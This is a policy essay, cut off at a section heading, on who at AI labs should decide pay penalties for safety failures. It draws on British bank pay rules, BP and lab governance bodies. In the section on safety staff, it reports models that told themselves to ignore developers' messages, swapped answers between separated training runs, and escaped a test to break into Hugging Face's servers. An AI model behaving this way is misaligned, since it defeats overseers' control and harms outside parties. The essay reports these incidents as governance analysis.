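# Who should decide AI lab employees' pay penalties for safety failures, and how independent that body can be

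## What a pay penalty for a safety failure is, and who could decide it

A pay penalty is a reduction, cancellation or recovery of an employee's pay because of a safety failure. Banks are the best-known users of pay penalties, and most of the vocabulary comes from the requirements British regulators have set for bankers' pay since 2011. The idea carries over to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they pay staff largely in shares handed over in stages. A lab therefore usually still holds a good deal of each employee's pay when something goes wrong.

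Somebody has to decide whether a failure happened, who was responsible and how much pay that person loses. The candidates include company directors, the company's safety staff and public regulators, and each has incentives to decide wrongly.

### Deferred pay, vesting, malus and clawback

Deferred pay is pay that a company awards now and hands over later. It vests when the employee has met the conditions for owning it, and in technology companies the main condition is usually staying in the job. Unvested equity is shares, or units that turn into shares, that the company has promised but the employee does not yet own.

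Penalties take two forms, depending on which side of vesting the money is. Malus means cutting or cancelling pay before the employee receives it. Clawback means recovering pay the employee already has. People often use the words interchangeably, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) notes before separating them. (The authority, or PRA, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and this document is its guidance to them on pay.)

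Suppose a company awards an employee 4,000 shares worth $100 each, and 1,000 of them vest at the end of each year. After two years, the employee owns 2,000 shares and the other 2,000 are unvested. After a safety failure comes to light, the company cancels half of the unvested shares, which is called malus. It also demands 500 of the vested shares back, which is called clawback. At the original price, the malus costs the employee $100,000 and the clawback $50,000. If the share price has tripled, the same decision costs $450,000 instead of $150,000, so a body that sets a penalty in shares does not really control its size in dollars.

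Malus is much easier to carry out than clawback, because the company only has to withhold pay. Clawback means recovering money from someone who may have sold the shares, spent the proceeds and left. The binding British rules, in the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* part, address this partly by requiring banks to defer at least 40% of variable pay (bonuses and share awards) over at least four years. This applies to better-paid staff whose work can materially affect a bank's risks. The bank must also be able to claw that pay back for at least seven years after awarding it, and can extend this to ten years for a senior manager if an investigation is under way.

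Even within the deferral period, shares can vest before an investigation ends. In the example, at least 1,000 more shares would vest during an eighteen-month investigation, and the company would then have to try to recover them instead of cancelling them. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects banks to freeze vesting for anyone under an investigation that could end in a penalty, until the bank has decided the case and told the employee.

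### Why so much AI lab pay is exposed

Awarding equity costs a young company no cash up front, and it makes leaving early expensive for employees. AI labs have relied on it heavily. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £87.3 million on wages and about £168 million on share awards in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's accounts. Equity therefore made up roughly two-thirds of pay. The subsidiary had an average of 110 staff, who cost about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026), which used the same accounts.

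Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a larger example of the same practice. Its employees held around 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. They also held over 1.1 billion other equity awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued these holdings at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the listing price of $83, for a company of about 5,300 people. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average at over $40 million per employee. Individual holdings varied widely. Cameron cites one estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which would leave roughly half the staff below that amount.

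Malus can reduce only pay that has not yet vested. Founders and early employees have probably vested most of their holdings, so a scheme that used only malus would most affect recent hires, who tend to have the least say over how a lab runs its tests.

Labs also already have a crude version of the penalty. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up all of it. A lab that dismissed someone at the same stage would normally keep the unvested equity too, which amounts to malus at 100%, whatever the employee did. A proper scheme would add a smaller penalty than dismissal and a process for reaching it.

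A search in early December 2026 found no AI lab with a published malus or clawback term for safety failures. The search was thin and looked mostly at Anthropic, so a term could still exist in the equity plans Anthropic filed for its listing or in the pay policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. The closest published term concerns competition rather than safety. Anthropic employees lose a special class of voting stock, which carries no economic rights, if they go to work for a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

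Evidence about who should decide therefore has to come mostly from other industries, above all banking. British bank rules are a useful, detailed example of a scheme that real companies have to operate, though they do not bind AI labs.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an AI lab engineer with $2 million of unvested equity approved a change that let a model under test reach the internet. A manager had set the deadline for the work, and someone had warned the chief executive about the risk.

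These facts show both that an engineer made a bad call and that a chief executive heard a warning and kept the deadline. Blame could fall on the engineer or on the company's leaders, and the leaders are best placed to influence where it falls.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to look beyond the person who directly caused a failure and consider anyone who knew of it, or reasonably should have known, and did not take adequate steps. It also names people whose seniority makes them indirectly accountable, including those who set the firm's culture and strategy, and staff in control functions (the risk, compliance and audit units meant to be independent of the business they check). Under that approach, an AI lab would consider the manager and the chief executive as well as the engineer, and perhaps whoever ran the lab's internal safety checks.

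A chief executive may also be far wealthier than the engineer. Losing half of the unvested equity would cost the engineer $1 million. By Cameron's account, each of Anthropic's seven founders held over $20 billion after the listing, and $1 million is 0.005% of $20 billion.

### The five decisions inside a penalty

"Deciding the penalty" sounds like one act. It is at least five, and different people could take them.

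1. Does the event count as a safety failure? The PRA Rulebook lists employee misbehaviour, material error and a material failure of risk management as grounds for both malus and clawback. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that a risk-management failure can count even when the firm loses nothing by it. That matters for the invented case, because the model may have reached the internet and done no harm there. The authority wants banks to write their criteria down in advance but to keep them "indicative and non-exhaustive", with the directors' pay committee free to add more. Some such freedom is hard to avoid when nobody can list every way an AI test might go wrong. It also lets a committee settle what counts after it has seen whose pay is at stake.

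2. What happened? This is fact-finding: who approved the change, what the tests had shown, what the warning to the chief executive actually contained. Banks are supposed to give their pay and risk committees root-cause analyses, audit findings and the results of any outside review.

3. Who was responsible? Banks answer this through what they call accountability reviews, which cover people responsible by virtue of seniority or oversight as well as those directly involved. The engineer, the manager and the chief executive would each have something to say here, and the authority expects a bank to let people under investigation make their case.

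4. How large is the penalty? A bank may weigh how culpable a person was and how close to the incident. It must also consider a list of consequences, among them fines, financial losses, reputational damage, harm to customers and the cost of compensating them. For a near miss at an AI lab most of these could come out at or near zero, however dangerous the lapse. An AI lab that copied the list would have to add some measure of the harm that could have followed.

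5. Who hears an appeal? The authority's chapter on malus and clawback entitles employees to written reasons as well as a chance to speak. It does not provide for an appeal to anyone else.

One body need not make all five decisions. The authority expects each bank's procedure to name the roles, departments and committees that report, escalate and decide cases, which assumes some division of labour. But the decisions depend on one another, and fact-finding probably matters most. If the account of the incident omits the warning to the chief executive, even a fair committee will penalise only the engineer.

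### What makes a body independent

Independence has several parts, and a body can have some without the others.

Members of the deciding body have a reason not to rule against a chief executive who can replace them. The PRA Rulebook requires a large bank's remuneration committee to consist of board members with no executive role in the firm, but that requirement doesn't determine who picks them.

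The same rules also restrict the members' own pay. A bank may not give non-executive directors variable pay for that role, so they get no bonus when the bank has a good year. Control-function staff can receive bonuses, but the bank must tie their pay to the objectives of their own function and not to the results of the business areas they check. The remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, which takes at least some control over it away from the executives those officers monitor.

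Company equity is a separate problem from pay, and at an AI lab it may be the bigger one. A finding that a lab lost control of a model under test could lower its share price, and members of the deciding body who own shares would then lose money. After resigning, Coxon offered his lack of equity as a reason to believe him: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The British ban on variable pay for non-executives does not cover shares a director already owns.

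How much a committee's independence helps depends on who controls its information. A committee without its own access to test logs and staff must rely on what managers choose to pass on, and in the invented case some of those under scrutiny are managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects internal audit, compliance, risk and legal staff to give the deciding committee the information it needs, but this helps only as far as those staff are themselves independent.

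The last part is whether the body's decisions bind. Even the bank model is weaker here than it looks, because under the PRA Rulebook the remuneration committee prepares pay decisions that affect the firm's risks, but the board makes them. A board that includes the chief executive could in principle reject a recommendation to cut the chief executive's pay, though members with a personal stake would ordinarily have to stand aside.

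A body is often independent in some respects but not others. An outside auditor may own no shares in the lab, yet the lab chooses and pays the auditor. An internal safety team may have direct access to the logs but still report to the chief executive. Calling either one "independent" is therefore not very informative without specifying in what respect.

### The other tests, and the five candidates

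Independence alone would not be enough. A deciding body also needs the expertise to tell a careless approval from a reasonable one that turned out badly. In the invented case, that means understanding how the lab isolates models during tests. The body needs a fair procedure that lets the engineer see the evidence and respond to it before losing $1 million. It also needs to withstand pressure from the company's leaders. Formal independence helps with this, but directors who have every formal protection may still give way if they think the company cannot do without its chief executive.

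Five kinds of body could plausibly do the job:

- The remuneration committee is the group of directors that sets senior pay (Americans call it the compensation committee), and in banks it already handles malus and clawback.
- The company's own safety staff know the systems best and are the nearest thing an AI lab has to a bank's control functions.
- Mission-guarding bodies exist to hold a lab to its stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has financially disinterested trustees who elect a majority of the board, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee that oversees safety and model releases.
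- Outside auditors or panels would come from beyond the company, to establish the facts, to rule on the penalty, or both.
- Regulators could decide cases themselves, or write rules that fix the penalty in advance and leave the company little to decide.

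## The case for the board's remuneration committee

In most large companies, the remuneration committee already sets executives' pay and can cut it. An AI lab that wanted pay penalties could add them to that committee's work. American share plans usually let the board or this committee write the terms of each award, so the committee could include a malus clause in every new grant. Adding one to existing awards is harder, because plans commonly bar a company from changing an award to the holder's disadvantage without the holder's consent. A new scheme might therefore take several years to cover most of a lab's unvested equity.

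Directors also owe the company legal duties of care and loyalty, which in principle stop them from sparing a friend when that would harm the company. Anthropic's directors have further obligations because the company is a public benefit corporation, as it explained in its October 2026 filing. Such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. A remuneration committee there would therefore have good legal grounds for penalising a lapse that cost shareholders nothing.

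The committee can also weigh a penalty against the rest of a person's pay. Losing $500,000 of unvested shares may be a disaster for one employee but barely noticeable to an executive about to receive ten times as much. A committee that controls both penalties and new awards can allow for that, but it can also undo its own penalty by cancelling $500,000 of shares in March and adding $500,000 to the next grant in the autumn.

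Even losing their entire pay package may not matter to the richest executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of a founder's holding of over $20 billion. Anthropic also pays its seven founders on a principle of parity, as Gerut reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). Penalizing one founder would either break that principle or mean cutting the pay of the other six, who might have done nothing wrong.

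### How British banks do it

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects every bank with more than £20 billion of assets, and more complex banks with more than £4 billion, to have a remuneration committee. At smaller banks the whole board can do the job. Under the regulator's rulebook, the committee's make-up must allow "competent and independent judgment", and its members must consider the public interest as well as shareholders' long-term interests, an instruction that an ordinary American company's committee does not have.

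The rules also require a bank to at least consider a cut whenever a case meets its criteria. After misbehaviour, a material error or a material failure of risk management, the bank "should" reduce unvested pay (malus) and must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount of vested pay (clawback). Reasonable evidence is enough for misbehaviour or error. A material downturn in financial performance is a ground for malus but not for clawback, so an employee can lose unvested shares because their unit had a bad year.

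Reasonable evidence is a fairly low standard of proof. It lets a committee act before a court or regulator has proved anything, which would suit an AI lab that needs to decide before the next batch of shares vests, but it also makes mistakes more likely. The Prudential Regulation Authority partly allows for this by expecting banks to revisit a penalty they imposed before they knew the full impact of a failure. A lab might need to do the same if a model escaped a test environment and the lab found months later that the model had left a copy of itself elsewhere.

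When risk or compliance staff are worried about how someone behaves or the risks that person takes, the authority expects them to have significant input into that person's award, not just to supply evidence once an investigation is under way. Leaving them out may itself indicate that the bank has broken the rules. In an AI lab, the equivalent would be a right for the head of safety testing to comment each year on the pay of the people who build and release models, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

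To trace responsibility up the management chain, the authority expects banks to divide each senior manager's job into written tasks before any failure occurs, including any urgent work the regulator has asked for. Banks are then supposed to consider how the manager performed those tasks when setting variable pay. A lab could write into its chief executive's duties that any serious safety warning needs a documented answer before testing continues. Continuing to test without that answer in order to meet a deadline would then be a failure at a written task, and the directors would find it harder to call it a reasonable judgement. Where a failure was collective, a bank can shrink the bonus pool for a business unit or the whole firm.

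Banks still have a lot of discretion. The authority doesn't set penalty amounts, so two committees could in principle cut pay by 10% and 60% for the same lapse and both comply. But a bank should document what it would have paid without the penalty, which makes it harder to inflate a bonus and then announce a cut. It should also be able to show how much each incident reduced each employee's pay, and the authority can ask to see the figures. An AI lab that adopted the same procedure voluntarily would have no regulator checking its records, and the procedure probably owes much of its effect to those checks.

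British banks have also had to deal with employees who escape a penalty by changing jobs. A new employer will often compensate a recruit for unvested shares lost by leaving, which is called a buy-out. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook requires the new bank's contract to let it reduce or recover the buy-out. If the old bank decides it would have penalised the person had they stayed, it notifies the new bank, which must apply the penalty to the buy-out. This works because both banks are under the same rules. AI labs compete hard for each other's researchers, and without a similar agreement one lab could reimburse a recruit for another lab's penalty.

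### BP's two committees

Directors who set pay are rarely experts in safety, so a board can ask a different committee to assess it. The oil company BP did this after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. According to its annual remuneration reports from the following years, BP deferred part of each executive director's bonus into shares for three years. The remuneration committee could release only some of the shares, or none, if safety and environmental results had materially worsened or if major incidents had revealed underlying weaknesses in how BP managed safety. Before deciding, the committee took advice from a separate board committee on safety, ethics and the environment.

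Under this arrangement, the safety directors work out why a well blew out and the pay directors decide how much pay to cut, so each committee works within its expertise. The test of underlying weaknesses also makes them consider how the company manages danger, as well as the damage done. An AI lab would want to extend the test to near misses, since BP's wording covered only major incidents.

But advice is not binding, so BP's remuneration committee could in principle have heard that safety was getting worse and still released the shares. A lab could instead give the safety committee the final decision on whether a failure occurred and how serious it was, leaving the remuneration committee to decide only the amount of the penalty.

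BP's directors also had an easier judgment to make than an AI lab's directors would. Oil companies have long counted injuries, spills and leaks, so a safety committee can see whether the numbers are rising. AI labs have no comparable shared measure of loss-of-control incidents. BP also applied the deferred-share test only to a handful of executives, based on company-wide results. Its experience is good evidence that two committees can divide the work, but gives little indication of whether they could fairly judge one engineer's decision.

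### What the directors stand to lose

American companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock. Suppose a committee member owns 20,000 shares in a lab, worth $83 each, the price at which Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public. If news of a safety penalty lowers the share price by 10%, that member's $1.66 million holding loses $166,000 in value.

One reply is that the same director would lose far more in a disaster and so has good reason to deter carelessness. That is plausible for failures that would wreck the company, but less convincing for a near miss unknown to outsiders, where the finding itself could hurt the share price. Listed American companies must also disclose what they pay their top executives, so a large cut to the chief executive's equity would probably become public, while a cut to an engineer's would not. Directors worried about the share price therefore have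 a reason to penalise the engineer but not the chief executive.

Chief executives also tend to influence who joins the board, even where they have no formal say, because they suggest candidates and meet them before the board decides. A director who joined this way may be reluctant to take away the chief executive's pay. Anthropic is partly an exception. Before its listing, the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had four seats, one of them vacant.

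Even there, the chief executive could break a tied vote. With six directors, a proposal to penalise another executive could have split the board three to three, leaving the decision to the chief executive. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before listing, so the tie-break may have changed.

Limited expertise is a more ordinary problem. The trust's three sitting directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who has run the drug company Novartis. They have extensive experience running large companies, and Narasimhan's includes products that can kill people if a trial goes wrong. None of them made a career of testing AI models, so they would depend on somebody else's account to judge questions like whether an engineer should have spotted a hole in a test environment.

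### Listing rules and the controlled-company exemption

The main American safeguards come from the stock exchanges. Nasdaq's listing rules require a compensation committee of at least two directors, all of them independent. Directors do not qualify as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years. In most cases, they also do not qualify if they received more than $120,000 from it in a year for anything other than serving on the board. When choosing members, the board must also consider each candidate's consulting fees and ties to the company's affiliates. The chief executive may not be present while the committee discusses or votes on his or her pay.

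These rules deal with jobs and side payments much better than with share ownership. Under Nasdaq's guidance, owning stock does not by itself stop a director from being independent, so the director with $1.66 million of shares would qualify as independent. The rules also don't require directors to know anything about the company's technology.

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from the requirement to have an independent compensation committee. A company is controlled when one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies also don't need a majority of independent directors or independent control over nominations, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

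Anthropic described itself as a controlled company in its October filing and again in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Its founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Controlled companies can choose whether to use their exemption from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent compensation committee. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes, has qualified for years but has kept an independent compensation committee. It is not clear whether Anthropic will use the exemption, or who sits on its compensation committee. If Anthropic uses it, the chief executive and the president could take part in setting penalties for the managers who report to them. Even if it does not, Nasdaq gives newly listed companies a year to make every committee member independent. Anthropic expected trading to begin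 on 19 November 2026, so the full requirement might not apply until late 2027.

OpenAI is privately held, so no stock exchange requires it to have a compensation committee, and it is unclear which body sets pay there. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a board compensation committee that sets pay for the group's most senior executives. An engineer at Google DeepMind, the group's AI lab, would be several layers of management below the people whose pay that committee usually decides.

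### The engineer's case

The committee might never consider the hypothetical case of the engineer whose change let a model reach the internet. American compensation committees normally set pay for a few top executives and leave everyone else's to management. Unless the scheme's rules were different, the manager who set the deadline, or the chief executive, would decide the engineer's penalty.

Suppose the scheme did send such cases to the committee, and the lab had copied the banks and BP. The lab would freeze vesting for all three people while safety staff worked out how the model escaped. A safety committee would then decide whether the incident revealed a weakness in the lab's testing, and the remuneration committee would set the amounts. The remuneration committee might take $200,000 from an engineer who made an understandable mistake under pressure, and a larger share of the manager's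 equity for creating the pressure.

The committee would also have the power to penalise the chief executive. If all the chief executive's shares had already vested, malus would have no effect, and the directors would have to claw shares back or withhold the next award. At a listed lab they would also have to explain the decision to shareholders, in effect announcing that the chief executive had been warned about a dangerous test and had carried on. They could act only if they knew about the warning, and their information would come mostly from the lab's safety staff, who may report to the chief executive.

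## The case for the company's own safety staff

An AI lab's safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them and write the rules for handling them. A lab could let them decide pay penalties as well as supply the evidence. They understand the work better than directors do and can act sooner. But they answer to the chief executive, usually through a manager, and most of them own shares in the company.

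### What safety staff can see

Outsiders can find it hard even to recognise a failure at an AI lab. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several that the company made public in September. One unreleased model, which summarised its own work so that it could continue long tasks, added instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions. Other models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

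To decide whether an engineer should have prevented a safety failure, someone has to read the logs, know which rules applied that week and have a sense of how a careful colleague would have acted. Safety staff do much of this in their ordinary work.

They can also be quick. Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases take longer. Those deadlines are for telling the public what a model did, and working out who was to blame would take longer. Still, if a lab's shares vest every three months, about two-thirds of the time a one-month investigation will finish before the next batch vests.

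Staff can work close to the systems without monitoring them. OpenAI disclosed the earliest of the six incidents about eleven months after it happened. In July 2026 the company also revealed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a lab's safety staff had chosen which models to monitor, they would share responsibility for such a failure and would be investigating themselves.

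### The posts that already exist

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve AI companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. All twelve planned some internal or external oversight of whether they followed their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a post that could be expanded into a body that decides pay penalties, though neither post has any known power over pay.

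OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders from several departments. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could cause severe harm, the group reviews test results and safeguards before a release and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group taking part. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports.

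A member who recommended cutting a senior executive's pay could therefore be out of the group within a year without anyone dismissing them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI labs on safety, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group. That would give the group's conclusions real force, but the chief executive would still choose its members.

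Two other OpenAI commitments come closer to pay penalties. The company promises to investigate reported breaches of the Preparedness Framework and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but doesn't specify who chooses the action or whether it can include a pay penalty. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, response teams investigate an incident's root cause, scope and impact. That covers much of the fact-finding a penalty requires, but the steps OpenAI describes don't include deciding which employee was responsible.

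These arrangements can change quickly. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the group's powers may already have changed. The same month, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Putting risk specialists inside engineering teams may well help them spot problems, but they would then work alongside the people whose pay they might have to cut.

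Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a single person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. The company committed to appointing one in the first version of that policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approved decisions on training and releasing models, received anonymous reports of breaches from staff and had to tell the board about the most dangerous ones. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the officer's duties may have changed. In March, it also published more channels for reporting breaches and a way for staff to ask informally about possible ones.

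An officer who already receives reports of breaches and can contact the board directly could plausibly run an investigation. Anthropic gave such a post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024, though it is unclear whether he still holds it. Junior staff and most executives would struggle to intimidate a founder. But a finding that lowered the share price by 1% would cost a founder in that post more than $200 million.

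### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups, called lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business, such as traders, and they are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and check that the traders keep to them. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board.

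In an AI lab, the engineers who build and release models would be the first line, and the safety staff would mostly be the second. The division is less clear than in a bank because many safety researchers also help build the models. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is changing the product and could make a mistake that deserves a penalty.

Risk and compliance staff seem well placed to penalise colleagues, since they wrote the rules and notice when someone breaks them. But they may also have approved the work that failed. If the safety team signed off on a test environment and a model then escaped from it, the team would have to judge whether the engineer was careless, and would have a reason not to admit that it had missed the same flaw. Internal auditors avoid this conflict because they normally stay out of management decisions so that they can judge them fairly later.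 If they set penalties, though, someone else would have to audit that part of their work.

British banks avoid both difficulties by having risk, compliance and audit staff supply evidence and advice while directors decide. An AI lab could also let its safety staff rule on whether an incident was a safety failure, provided that nobody who had approved the work took part.

Colleagues might also tell safety staff less if safety staff could cut their pay. American aviation had this problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has collected the reports and removed identifying details. Similarly, an engineer who suspects a leak in a test environment may prefer to fix it quietly if the safety staff could take away $500,000 of the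 engineer's unvested shares. The lab would then never learn how long the leak had been there.

This is a strong reason to separate the staff who receive voluntary reports from anyone who sets penalties, even if both belong to the safety department.

### Paying safety staff in cash

AI labs generally pay the people who evaluate risks partly in equity, as they do other technical staff. An evaluator who reports that a model is too dangerous to release may therefore lose a lot of money, because the shares are likely to fall if the company stops releasing models. In 2024, AI safety researchers discussed a proposal to address this problem by having labs pay risk evaluators in cash.

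A safety employee with $10 million of shares, which is probably near the middle of the range at Anthropic after its listing, would lose $1 million if a finding lowered the share price by 10%. Replacing the equity with cash would be expensive, but a lab could probably afford it for a small team. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £1.5 million per employee on share awards in 2025, and at that rate, replacing the awards for 50 evaluators would cost about £76 million a year. The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people would find it harder to move in and out of the role.

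The main objection to paying evaluators in cash in the 2024 discussion was that equity makes their warnings more believable. If an evaluator stands to lose $1 million by recommending a delay and recommends it anyway, colleagues can infer that the danger is serious. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else also remain part of the group, and engineers may accept a costly decision more readily from a peer than from someone who seems to be on a rival side. The researcher who raised this objection still favoured cash, because evaluators at real companies can be corrupted.

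Others replied that a company should act on an evaluator's estimate of the risk regardless of how much giving it cost the evaluator. That is surely right as an ideal. In practice, how much equity helps depends on whether a lab's bigger problem is evaluators keeping quiet or leaders ignoring them.

The argument about believable warnings is weaker for a body that imposes penalties, because a penalty, unlike an evaluator's warning, takes effect whether or not colleagues find it convincing. The safety staff would also lose no money by penalising an engineer in private. Like directors who own shares, they would risk losing money mainly by penalising a top executive.

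The point about colleagues' trust applies better. An engineer might more readily accept a $150,000 penalty from people who work to the same deadlines and own shares in the same company. But close colleagues may also be the engineer's friends, or may have fallen out with the engineer over an earlier release.

On balance, cash looks like the better form of pay for anyone who sets penalties, provided part of it is deferred. Safety staff can be at fault too, and a lab that pays them only in monthly salary has no unvested pay to cut. The lab could defer part of their cash for three years. A fixed sum of $300,000 would not shrink if the share price fell, and the lab could still withhold it from someone who had carelessly approved a dangerous test.

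### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Changing how safety staff are paid does not limit the company's power to dismiss them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company's investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that eight days later the company described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI gave no further details.

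Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They also said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

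Each gave a different account of what had happened. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He has written that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni had been working with other labs on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

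Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted clear written rules on what work with outside safety organisations was allowed. They had heard a rumour about a board memo that someone had shared, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Critics read the dismissals as a warning to everyone else. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argued that OpenAI had policed its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, and they relied partly on the researchers' own statements.

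No one disputes that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation into OpenAI's most serious known incident, or that the company removed them within about three months of disclosing the incident. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a safety employee deciding whether to penalise a senior manager would have to consider that the company could remove them too. Whistleblower law might help the employee afterwards, but probably too late to save the investigation.

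As far as anyone has reported, none of the three researchers had ruled against an executive, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI punishes staff for findings it dislikes. The company may also have proof of misconduct that it has chosen not to publish. If its account is right, the case raises a different worry, which is whether safety staff who handle colleagues' pay and private messages can keep them confidential. If the researchers are right, they were dismissed with little warning for conduct their managers had accepted, and few people would want to judge their bosses if they could lose their jobs that way.

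### Stronger risk staff in banks

European Union law partly addresses this problem in banks, which can't remove their head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise the executives. A lab could give the same protection to anyone investigating a safety failure, at least until the case was over. It could still dismiss an investigator for real misconduct, but the chief executive couldn't make that decision alone.

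Some evidence also suggests that powerful risk staff make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index covered factors such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

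During the 2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better share returns and lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses. Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score tended to precede lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

This supports giving safety staff more authority, but only indirectly. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the board's caution. The risk officers in the study also mostly worked by limiting risks in advance, and Ellul and Yerramilli did not test whether they would have been fair or brave in cutting colleagues' pay. Ellul and Yerramilli do use pay as a sign of standing, which suggests that a lab moving its safety staff to cash should keep their total pay close to that of the people they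 oversee.

### The engineer's case before the safety staff

In the invented case, safety staff might know within days that the engineer's change had let the model reach the internet. They could see from the logs when the engineer approved it and how close that was to the manager's deadline. They might also have a copy of the warning to the chief executive, since one of them could well have written it. That person would be a witness and would have to stay out of the decision, as would anyone who had checked the test environment beforehand and passed it.

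Suppose the others formed a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but with the power to recommend penalties. They might propose taking $150,000 from the engineer and $400,000 from the manager, and record that the chief executive had received the warning and kept the deadline. Their recommendation would go to the chief executive, who could approve both cuts and reject the finding about the warning.

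The directors could overrule that, but only if they saw the original findings. The lab could require safety staff to send their findings to the board and the chief executive at the same time. The value of this rule would depend heavily on which directors received the findings and whether they owed their seats to the chief executive.

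## The case for Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee

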